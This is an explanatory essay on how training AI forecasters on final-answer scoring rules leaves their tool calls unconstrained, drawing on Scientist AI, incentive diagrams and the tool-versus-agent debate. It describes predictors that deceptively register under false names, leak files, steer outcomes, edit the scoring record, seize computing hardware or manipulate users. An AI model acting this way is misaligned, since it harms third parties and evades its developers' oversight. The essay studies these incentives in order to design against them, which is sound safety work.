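# Tool calls that a loss on final answers leaves unconstrained in AI predictors

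## How a predictor is trained and where its tool calls enter

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Researchers have trained large language models to do this for questions in ordinary language. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used questions such as whether an upcoming official report would show a yearly rise in US consumer prices of at least 4%. During training, the model states a probability, and a formula uses that probability and the actual outcome to compute a penalty, called the loss. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the loss tends to fall.

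Many predictors now search news archives, open documents and run code before giving a probability. The usual loss depends only on that probability and the outcome. Some proposals for safe AI rely on the mathematics of this loss, and researchers disagree about how much of the safety argument still holds once the predictor has tools.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose the yes/no question is whether a certain bridge design will fail its load test, and one in five designs of this type fails. That rate is the prior, the probability of failure before anyone has examined this particular design. An engineer then runs a simulation that flags 90% of the designs that will fail and 2.5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 200 will fail, and the simulation flags 180 of them. It also flags 20 of the 800 sound designs. The probability that a flagged design will fail is therefore 180/200, or 0.9.

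That 0.9 is the posterior, the probability of an answer given a prior and the available evidence. Bayes' rule is the general form of the calculation:

P(fail | flag) = P(flag | fail) × P(fail) / P(flag) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.9

The posterior can still be wrong, even when the arithmetic is correct, if the simulation's error rates are inaccurate or the one-in-five figure came from a different sort of bridge.

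Developers who want a model to report posteriors cannot look up the right posterior for a question about next month's news. They only learn the outcome. They therefore need a penalty that they can compute from the stated probability and the outcome, and that still pushes the model towards the posterior over many questions. They mostly use two formulas for this.

The Brier loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a bridge failing, its loss is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the bridge fails and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it holds. A predictor that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every question. For questions with more than two answers, researchers usually add up the squares over all the answers. This version gives a loss of 0.5 for an even split between two answers,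 so Brier figures from different papers are not always on the same scale.

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. For the same forecast of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the bridge fails and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it holds. The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier loss on a yes/no question never exceeds 1, but the log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the wrong answer approaches 1. Turtel and colleagues clipped every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log loss at about 6.9.

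### Why there is one best answer

Both formulas are strictly proper losses, which means a forecaster expects the lowest penalty only when it reports the probabilities it believes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for such a loss, in 1950, and wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

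A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects the event to happen seven times in ten. Its expected Brier loss for stating 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For stating 0.6 it is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22, and 0.8 comes out at 0.22 as well. The log loss has its minimum in the same place:

| Stated probability (true belief 0.7) | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
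|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty and doesn't depend on p. The first term is the extra loss from stating something other than q. It is zero only at p = q, so stating q minimizes the expected loss for any belief.

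Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. The zero–one loss is 1 when a forecast leans the wrong way and 0 when it leans the right way, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives it as the standard example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. The forecaster with a 70% belief expects a loss of 0.3 whether it says 51%, 70% or 99%, so the honest report minimizes its expected loss, but so does any other report above 50%.

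A strictly proper loss is lowest on average when the model states the true probabilities, but real training stops short of that minimum. Turtel and colleagues trained the same language model on 7,076 resolved news questions under five strictly proper losses, all with the same best answer to every question, and held the data and settings fixed. In all five versions, the Brier loss on unseen questions fell from the original model's 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Yet their calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies, differed by a factor of two.

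### Why a single best answer appeals to safety researchers

The researchers who have most emphasised this property are working on a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. The central component is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the organisation building the system, gives an example in which the predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

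They worry that an AI system may pick up goals that nobody gave it and shape its answers to serve them. To do that without being penalized in training, the system needs a choice between answers that the loss treats as equally good. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the design, calls such choices "degrees of freedom" that a hidden agent could use to influence the world. One such choice arises when a question assumes something impossible. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so any number satisfies the training objective, and a predictor with goals of its own could give whichever number nudged its users toward them.

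Where the best answer is unique, training discourages that kind of shading. Suppose the posterior for the bridge is 0.9 and a predictor says 0.6 because it favours getting the bridge built. By the formula above, its expected Brier loss rises by 0.3², or 0.09. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a training objective that equals zero at the posterior and is positive everywhere else. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, written for a general audience, Bengio was hopeful that spending more computing power on minimising such an objective makes the system both safer and more accurate. The 2026 paper is more guarded, stating that the right target is not enough by itself to prevent hidden agency in practice, and it adds conditions on the training process.

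The argument applies most cleanly to the object the paper defines, a function that assigns a number to each query. Such a function has no behaviour beyond the numbers it assigns, but a system that runs code and contacts databases to produce a number does. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the actions open to a system its "affordances" and count them as one of three ingredients of agency, alongside intelligence and goal-directedness. Tools are affordances in this sense.

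### Tool calls and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers give it tools by wrapping it in a program that scans the text for requests in a fixed format, executes them, and appends the results to the text so the model can continue from there. A tool call is an action the predictor takes in this way while forming an answer, such as running code, querying a database or calling another model. The trajectory is the sequence of reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs that ends in the answer.

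In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor of this kind on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The predictor can search a news archive, read full articles and run Python code before stating its probabilities. The archive contains only articles from before the forecast date, so the predictor cannot look up the outcome. AlphaBet builds on the *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) environment, whose benchmark runs allow up to 400 tool calls per forecast. Training reduced the predictor's Brier loss on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. This loss is summed over all the possible answers to a question, and spreading probability evenly across them would have scored 0.771.

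A penalty on the final answer can improve a model's searches even though the trainer doesn't score them. The trainer has the model attempt the same question several times, scores each final probability, and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes whole trajectories, including their searches, more likely if they scored above average and less likely if they scored below it. A type of search that tends to come before good forecasts therefore becomes more common.

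A final-answer loss is a training loss computed only from the reported probability and the outcome. Turtel and colleagues used rewards that fit this definition exactly for valid answers. Their predictor had no tools, but it reasoned in text before answering, and the most verbose of the five trained models wrote about seven times as much as the least verbose. Ye and colleagues come very close to a final-answer loss. They add one penalty for badly formatted answers and another for calling a tool by a name that the environment does not recognise. Otherwise, the reward is the negative Brier loss.

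*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor on events that have not happened yet, whereas AlphaBet uses past events and a fixed archive. Each evening the system collects questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The predictor must search the live internet at least once before answering, while the question is still open. The system stores the searches, their results and the final probability. A day later, it adds the outcome and computes the reward from the final probability and the outcome.

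### What a call can do besides return an answer

The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool call as an operation with two results, the feedback returned to the model and the resulting state of the environment, which the call may or may not have changed. A side effect is any change a tool call makes in the world beyond returning its output to the predictor. The trajectory may not reveal side effects, since a call can return "done" without listing what it changed. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) therefore treats the record of calls and their returns as separate from the record of successive environment states.

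Some tool calls only compute, such as the bridge simulation if it runs on an isolated machine. A reasoner with unlimited time could deduce the simulation's output from the design and the program code. A real predictor lacks that time, so in practice the output serves as evidence, as it did in the calculation of the 0.9.

Calls that fetch information are different, because even a perfect reasoner could not have deduced what they return. A search may turn up an inspection report on a sister bridge, which changes the posterior itself. Ye and colleagues make this distinction when they define the single best answer relative to the evidence, which includes what the predictor found by searching and reading but not its code or its reasoning.

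Other calls change something outside the predictor, for example by sending an email, editing a shared file or placing an order. Their purpose is this side effect, and they often return only a confirmation.

It is easier to sort calls this way than to sort tools. The same code interpreter can add two numbers or, if it has a network connection, upload a file. A web search fetches information but also leaves an entry in a server log. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, reflects this difficulty. It lets a tool's supplier label the tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside parties. A tool with no labels is treated by default as destructive and as reaching outside parties. The protocol's maintainers stress that the labels are hints, and that an untrustworthy supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

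### Two predictors and a bridge

Suppose two predictors receive the question about the bridge, and both can run the simulation and open network connections. The first runs the simulation, gets a flag and answers 0.9. The second runs it on the same inputs and gets the same flag, but sends a message to an outside server before answering 0.9. The message returns no information relevant to the design and doesn't affect whether the bridge fails.

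Both predictors gave the one best answer, so they incur the same losses. Each incurs a Brier loss of 0.01 and a log loss of 0.105 if the bridge fails, or 0.81 and 2.303 if it holds.

The message could be a harmless entry in a usage log, a copy of confidential drawings, or the first step of something the developers would have stopped had they known about it. The loss is the same in every case, so what determines whether a trained predictor sends the message?

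## What a loss on the final answer decides about tool calls, and what it does not

The loss does not determine whether the predictor sends the message. A short derivation shows this using only the definition of a strictly proper loss, so people who disagree about how safe such predictors are can all accept it. The derivation also shows which calls the loss does reward, and some of those matter more for safety than a stray message.

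### Only the posteriors count

Let x be the question and y the outcome. A policy is the predictor's rule for choosing its next call, or its final report, based on what it has seen so far. Following a policy, the predictor makes some calls, receives outputs o, and reports a probability q. We include in o a record of which calls it made, because a "yes" from a careless source is weaker evidence than one from a careful source. We assume for now that neither the calls nor the report can influence y.

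Once the outputs are in, only the report is left to choose. Because the loss is strictly proper, the best report is the posterior, P(y | x, o). Let H stand for the loss the predictor expects from that report. On a yes/no question with posterior p, H is p(1 − p) under the Brier loss and −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) under the log loss. The lowest expected loss that a policy can achieve is the average of H over all the outputs it might see:

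minimum expected loss = Σₒ P(o | policy) × H(P(y | x, o))

The outputs affect H only through the posterior they lead to. Two policies that are equally likely to reach any given posterior therefore have the same minimum expected loss, however else they differ.

In the bridge example, the simulation flags 200 of every 1,000 designs and clears the other 800. The posterior probability of failure is 0.9 after a flag and 0.025 after a clearance, since 20 of the cleared designs will fail. The expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.0244, or 0.0375, compared with 0.16 for a predictor that skips the simulation and reports the prior. Sending a message to an outside server changes neither the posteriors nor how often each occurs, so a predictor that runs the simulation and also sends the message has the same expected loss of 0.0375.

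The message is an unconstrained call, a tool call that a policy could add, drop or swap without changing the expected final-answer loss. Whether the predictor makes it must therefore depend on something other than the loss, which may be the habits of the original language model or chance. When a trainer scores several attempts at a question against their average, the message receives no credit on average, but it may receive credit in a particular batch if the attempts that included it happened to score well. The same weights also produce all of the model's behaviour, so an update that encourages thorough searching could also encourage other network activity.

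### Tools that compute and tools that inform

Some tools, such as calculators and code interpreters, bring in no new evidence. Suppose the prompt already contains everything relevant to a question, and a long calculation would show the posterior to be 0.9. The target is then fixed before the predictor does anything, and every trajectory that ends at 0.9 is optimal. A perfect reasoner needs no calls to reach 0.9, so the loss leaves all its calls to these tools unconstrained.

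A real predictor may need the calculation. If it would otherwise guess 0.7, the calculation lowers its expected log loss from 0.441 to 0.325. The loss rewards this reduction of 0.116 equally whether the predictor runs the code on an isolated machine, asks another model to do the sum, or uses unauthorised computing power.

The theory behind Scientist AI mostly concerns a fixed target of this sort, which Bengio and colleagues define as the posterior given a fixed dataset. They describe more computing power, not more data, as the way to approach it. Because the target is unique, it constrains what the predictor reports, but not how the predictor obtains the computing power or uses its tools along the way.

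Tools that bring in new information, such as the search that found the inspection report on the sister bridge, can change which answer is best. Each body of evidence still has one best answer, but the loss also favors evidence that leads to a lower H, so it pushes the predictor to choose its calls well. Even so, the best policy is usually not unique, because changing a call that the loss leaves unconstrained gives another optimal policy.

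### Four kinds of call

A yes/no question with a prior of 0.5 is enough to show what the loss does with different calls. Suppose one source gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is right, and another does so 95% of the time. The expected log losses are:

| What the predictor does | What it then reports | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no call | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Consults the 90% source | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 |
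| Consults the 90% source and causes a side effect | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Consults the 95% source, which it cannot use without a side effect | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.199 |
| Makes the event certain, before the outcome is settled | 1 | 0 |
| Tries to make the event happen, after the answer is on record | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Looks up the recorded answer | 1 or 0 | 0 |

An informative call lowers the loss. Consulting the source that is right 90% of the time cuts it by 0.368, and looking up a recorded answer cuts it by the full 0.693. The reduction is the same whether the record is public or the predictor broke into a private database to read it. AlphaBet's archive stops at the forecast date, so the predictor can't look up the answer there.

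**Unconstrained side effects.** Adding a side effect to the 90% source leaves the loss at 0.325, whether it is an extra line in a log or a leak of confidential files.

Training on the final answer can favour a tool call with side effects if the call provides better information. Suppose the 90% source is a public archive, and the 95% source is a members' database that the predictor can enter only by registering under a false name. The loss is 0.127 lower with the database, so training favours the false registration even though the loss has no term for it. If the developers supplied an equally accurate source that needed no registration, the loss would be the same with either one, and training would no longer favour registering.

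A predictor steers when it acts to change the outcome it is predicting instead of learning about it. If it can make the event certain, it can report 1 and incur no loss. The derivation extends to this case as long as the posterior accounts for the effects of the calls. Weaker steering also lowers the expected loss. A predictor that raises the chance of the event from 0.5 to 0.9 and then reports 0.9 expects a loss of 0.325, the same as it would expect from consulting the 90% source.

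Calls that only inform are easy to tell apart from calls that steer the event by looking at the average posterior, but the loss has no term for this average. When calls only inform, the posteriors average out to the prior. For example, the 90% source leads to 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Steering moves the average, so over many questions the event would happen more often than the prior implies.

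Training can reward a predictor for steering an outcome only if the outcome is still open when the predictor acts. The outcomes of archived questions are already fixed, but FutureWorld asks about the next day, so its outcomes can still change. A web search won't change the temperature in Dallas, but a predictor with a tool for posting online could affect the answer to a question about what people will be discussing tomorrow.

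### The value of information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision-maker who can learn something for free before choosing never expects to do worse by learning it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) gives a short proof. Someone who chooses now must pick the same act whatever they might have learned, so the most they can expect is the highest average utility of any single act. Learning first lets them pick the best act in each case, and the average of those best utilities is at least as high.

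A predictor's acts are its reports. Without the 90% source, it must give the same report for both possibilities, and its best report is 0.5. With the source, it reports 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other. This lowers its expected loss from 0.693 to 0.325, and the drop is the value of the information.

Small pieces of evidence don't change most decisions. A person who will take an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds 30% gains nothing from learning that it is 62% rather than 60%. But under a strictly proper loss, each belief has a different best report, so any evidence that might shift the posterior at all has positive value. The loss therefore rewards research well past the point at which a user would stop caring.

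Evidence can still be redundant. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the case of two experts forecasting a coin of unknown bias, each of whom has seen it land heads once. Each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it is 3/4. A second signal identical to the first has no value. If a predictor asks two models that have read the same article, the second answer may be redundant in this way, and the loss on the final answer then doesn't constrain whether the predictor makes the second call. By contrast, a second, independent source that is right 90% of the time would cut the log loss from 0.325 to 0.179.

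A call that is uninformative on its own can also become informative in combination with another. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two fair coins landed heads. Seeing either coin leaves the probability at 0.5, but seeing both determines the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses this kind of structure, named XOR after the logical operation, as its example of signals without diminishing returns. Whether a call is unconstrained therefore depends on the rest of the trajectory. An auditor who deleted every call that didn't change the posterior when it was made could delete the one that made a later call decisive.

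Good's result also rests on assumptions. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and learning the villain's name would spoil the novel. This cannot happen under a final-answer loss, which depends only on the report and the outcome. Schwarz also points out that Good's result requires the facts not to depend on the decision to investigate, and this condition can fail for a predictor. Suppose a shipment has a 95% chance of arriving on time, but asking the supplier about it prompts a reshuffle that lowers the chance to 70%. Asking then raises the expected log loss from 0.199 to 0.611, unless the supplier's reply is informative enough to make up for it.

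### Losses that agree on the answer and disagree on the research

Every strictly proper loss favours the 95% source over the 90% source. Anyone who has the first can imitate the second by reversing its answer at random one time in eighteen, so the 90% source is a noisier version of the 95% one. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that no decision-maker does better with a source that is noisier in this sense. He also proved that if neither source is a noisier version of the other, some decision-makers will do better with the first and some with the second.

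Two strictly proper losses have the same best report for every belief, but different tool calls can minimize them. For example, a predictor might choose between the 90% source and one that settles the question 60% of the time and otherwise returns nothing. The Brier loss is 0.09 with the 90% source and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 with the other, so a predictor trained on it should consult the 90% source. The log loss is 0.325 with the 90% source and 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277 with the other, so a predictor trained on log loss should consult the second source instead.

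They also differ in how much research they reward when research has a cost. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, modelled a forecaster who has to predict tomorrow's flip of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Today the forecaster may flip the coin as often as it likes, at a cost of c per flip. After k heads in n flips it believes that the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Under any strictly proper rule another flip always raises the expected reward, but the gain shrinks roughly as 1/n², and the forecaster stops when the gain falls below c. For a coin with bias p this happens after about

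n = √( p(1 − p) R″(p) / 2c )

flips, where R(p) is the expected reward for honestly reporting p, and R″(p) measures how sharply R curves at that point. A rule with a more sharply curved reward pays more for telling nearby probabilities apart.

To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale each one so that a forecaster who never flips the coin expects a reward of 0 and one who knows its bias expects 1. If each flip subtracts 0.0001 from the reward, the formula gives about 161 flips under the logarithmic rule, whatever the bias. Under the quadratic rule, which is the Brier loss turned into a reward, it gives about 173 flips for a fair coin and about 104 for one that lands heads one time in ten. A predictor trained on the Brier loss therefore has less reason to research questions whose answers already look fairly certain.

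When the penalty per flip, c, is small, the average error of the final forecast is proportional to c^¼ times a number that depends only on the scoring rule. This number is 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, 0.279 for the quadratic rule and 0.296 for the less common spherical rule. The lowest possible value is 0.253, so the logarithmic rule is within 3% of the best. The choice of rule can matter more in other settings. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) found that standard rules such as the quadratic can be very far from optimal when a forecaster chooses between two levels of effort.

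The scale of the loss matters as well as its shape. Multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change which report is best, but it makes the reduction in expected loss from each piece of information ten times larger relative to a fixed penalty per call. If training includes no such penalty, there is nothing to weigh that reduction against, so the loss favors making every informative call possible, up to whatever limit the developers set.

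### When the forecaster can change the outcome

The members' database helped the predictor learn about an outcome it could not alter. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies forecasters who can alter the outcome. For example, a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward sabotage. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes the 2009 paper's model as one in which experts first report and can then act to change the probabilities.

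Shi and colleagues call a forecasting mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of the principal, the person or organisation that wants the forecast. They characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

A proper loss can remove a forecaster's incentive to cause an event that the principal does not want. Suppose the principal adds a penalty of 1 to the Brier loss if the event happens, whatever the forecast was. Because the penalty does not depend on the report, a forecaster that leaves the outcome alone still minimizes its expected loss by reporting honestly. A forecaster that has reported 0.9 now loses 1.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so it gains nothing by causing the event. The same is true of every other report, because causing the event can never reduce the Brier loss by more than 1. With the log loss,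 no finite penalty is enough unless the trainer clips the forecasts, because the loss for a wrong forecast otherwise has no upper limit.

Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) proposed a similar remedy for software projects in *Predicting Your Own Effort*. If a worker is scored only on the accuracy of a ten-day forecast and finishes in six days, the worker does best to hold the finished code until day ten. Their solution adds a term f(x′) that falls as the completion time x′ increases. One such score is f(x′) + 2x′x̂ − x̂², where x̂ is the forecast and f must fall steeply enough to outweigh any gain from delay. If no task can take longer than 20 days, f(x′) = −40x′ is steep enough. After a forecast of ten days, each day of delay then lowers the worker's score by 20 points, and the best forecast is still the expected completion time.

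These remedies can be expensive. Shi and colleagues showed that, with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay out on the order of n times as much as one that is not aligned. Roughly, this is because any agent might be the saboteur, so each needs a stake large enough to deter it.

Payments matter less when the forecaster is an AI system in training, but two other difficulties remain. The developers would have to decide for every question which outcome is worse, and by how much. The fee also gives the predictor a reason to prevent the event by any means, including ones the developers would reject. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and a fee for one outcome gives it such a stake by design. The fee also doesn't discourage side effects that leave the predicted outcome unchanged, such as a leak of the bridge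 drawings.

A forecaster may also influence the outcome without a tool call, through the report itself. A published forecast of a bank run can start one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) analyses two models in which a forecast shifts the probability of the event. Unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1, reporting it is not optimal under any strictly proper score, even if the forecaster is penalised when someone discovers the misreport. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that when a principal uses forecasts to choose between actions, an accurate forecaster has an incentive to push the principal towards whichever action has the more predictable result. He shows that a zero-sum competition between several forecasters removes this incentive.

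*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes a remedy closer to the fee, for cases where the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least some amount Δ. The forecaster's score consists mainly of the principal's utility, plus a reward for accuracy that is too small, relative to Δ, to make it worth steering the principal to a worse action. As with the software project, the remedy works because the forecaster's score depends more on the result than on the forecast's accuracy.

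### Which parts of the world the loss gives a reason to control

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to identify incentives from a causal influence diagram without calculating any losses. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, and another for its utility, which for a predictor is the negative of the loss. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

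Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can have what they call an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have a reason to change those opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. The designers can cut the path by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

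Their results cover a single decision, but a predictor with tools makes at least two, since it calls a tool and then reports. One way round this is to assume that the predictor will report the posterior, which makes the report an automatic consequence of what it sees. The tool call is then the only decision left, and the paths from it are easy to trace:

| Part of the world | Path from the call to the loss | Possible reason to control it |
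|---|---|---|
| An outside server that receives a stray message | None | No |
| An outcome that is still open and within reach | Call → outcome → loss | Yes |
| An outcome settled before the call | None | No |
| The record the trainer uses for scoring, if a tool can edit it | Call → record → loss | Yes |
| A source the predictor consults | Call → source's output → report → loss | Yes |

The earlier result that steering gains nothing once the answer is on record holds only if the predictor cannot change the record. If it can, altering the entry to match its forecast reduces the loss to zero just as surely as causing the event would have. Consequence-invariant training is meant to rule out incentives of this general kind by ensuring that no signal rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers.

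The path through the source is harder to remove, since useful research needs it. A predictor could lower its loss by making a source more informative, for example by placing a sensor where there was none or pressing a reluctant witness for an answer. Rigging a source to always return "yes" would not help, because the source would no longer carry information about the outcome. In the proofs of Everitt and colleagues, controlling a variable can be valuable either because it affects utility directly or because it gives the agent more useful information.

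The diagrams are limited as an auditing method because they show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. A path that lowers the loss by a millionth looks the same as one that lowers it by half. The person drawing the diagram must also know what each tool can affect, which is hard when the tool is a code interpreter with an internet connection.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive also excludes side effects that do not influence the utility. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may change a variable in the same way even if no path leads from that variable to the utility. The predictor may have an incentive to control the false registration for the members' database, because the registration lies on a path to the loss by giving the predictor access to the better source. But suppose the database's owner also reports membership figures to advertisers.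 The false registration inflates those figures, which affect neither what the predictor can read nor its loss. The predictor has no incentive to control the figures, yet every optimal policy inflates them, because the predictor cannot reach the better source without registering.

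## The view that accurate prediction requires choosing actions

A useful predictor with tools has to decide which programs to run and which sources to consult, and some researchers think this already makes it an agent. Their argument is older than tool-using language models and grew out of a disagreement about whether an advanced AI could work like a map application.

### The tool AI debate

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that an AI built as a tool would be far safer than one built as an agent. Then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. He wrote that tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays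 it with its likely consequences and lets the user decide. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no goal that would be served by tricking a driver into taking it.

Some people had already argued to Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is an action. He replied that the tool would work from fixed data, though it might take a few simple actions that its developers had judged safe, such as querying a Google service. If more data would help, the tool would recommend collecting it and explain why. After successful tests, people could give it more freedom, one domain at a time. Under this arrangement, the predictor from the earlier example would report that the members' database was worth consulting, and a person would decide whether to register.

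Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that the proposal sounded safe only because it was written in English rather than mathematics. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the result of each and reports the best. No real planner can do this for hard problems. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position. They needed new mathematics, purpose-written code and a computer cluster. A machine that improved on human answers to such questions would also have to decide what to investigate, and to write and run its own programs.

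In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that even answering a simple question involves goals. In his example, a person who tells a stranger that it is 7:30 doesn't notice pursuing a goal, but implicitly wants to answer and has a brain organised to do so. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide, quotes his conclusion that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", for example when it plans what to find out.

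This is a weak sense of "goal". A pocket calculator has a goal in this sense, because it reliably displays the one right answer out of billions of possible outputs, yet it isn't dangerous. The argument that predictors are dangerous is incomplete without a reason why a process that reaches correct answers would interfere with the rest of the world.

### A machine that seizes computers to answer a question

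The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied such a reason in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He discussed oracles, systems that only answer questions, and warned against giving one the final goal of answering as accurately as possible. In one of his examples, a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, turns the Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation. Bostrom added that an oracle with accuracy as its goal would also have a reason to ensure that people ask it easy questions.

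Under log loss, the machine has a reason to keep working even when it is almost certain of the conjecture. If it gives the conjecture a probability of 0.999, its expected loss is 0.0079, and a proof would reduce that to zero. The improvement is tiny, but the loss includes no penalty for hardware, so nothing offsets it. Bostrom considered adding a second goal of affecting the world as little as possible except through the answers. He thought this more feasible than writing down a complete set of values, but warned that a poor measure of impact would lead to poor trade-offs.

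The example also assumes that the system will carry out any plan that lowers its expected loss, including plans it never tried in training. Training on the loss does not guarantee this. A predictor trained on an isolated machine with a fixed computing budget never received a lower loss for seizing hardware, though it might still generalise from "run more code" to "find more computers to run it on". How far trained systems generalise in this way is an empirical question that the thought experiment can't settle.

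### Choosing what to compute, read and call

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that a system that chooses which data to learn from and how much computation to use on each problem will do better than one that treats them all alike, because a system learns more from some data points than others and some problems need more computation. This argument doesn't depend on extreme plans.

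Gwern finds such decisions at every level of a modern AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how many steps to compute before answering, and when to consult an external memory or database. It can also choose which examples to train on, and one network can choose the design of another. A system can also act in an environment and learn from the results, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern treats each choice as a problem that reinforcement learning, the usual method for training agents, can solve. He concludes that an AI trained to act will eventually predict better than one confined to prediction.

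The gains from choosing well can be very large. Suppose an engineer wants to know the heaviest load, in whole tonnes, that a bridge design can bear, and knows that it is below 1,024 tonnes. Each run of a simulation shows whether the design survives one load. If the engineer has to pick all the loads in advance, guaranteeing the answer takes 1,023 runs, one for each tonne. If each result can guide the next choice, the engineer can start at 512 and halve the remaining range every time, which takes ten runs. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

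He also gives a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it matches the tool where actions are useless and can beat it where they help. This is close to Good's theorem about free information, with tool calls in place of evidence. Gwern makes the result conditional on the system having enough data to learn when acting is pointless and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

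Commercial pressure also favors letting systems act without human approval. If human review takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. Karnofsky's arrangement would have this problem. At Forecast-Dojo's limit of 400 tool calls, a person who took a minute to approve each one would add almost seven hours to a forecast. Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a clean example of a tool, since drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, which in turn changes Google's data.

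However, most of the choices on Gwern's list change little or nothing outside the computer. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine has no significant side effects, and AlphaGo played its games against itself on simulated boards. Critics of the essay have made this point, and one remarked that a system that picks its own training examples is still very far from full autonomy. The list is good evidence that accurate prediction requires good choices, but much weaker evidence that it requires acting on the world.

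One of his cases does involve acting on people. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, and the lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The explanation given was, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." The gain came from changing the users, and a predictor that did this would be steering them.

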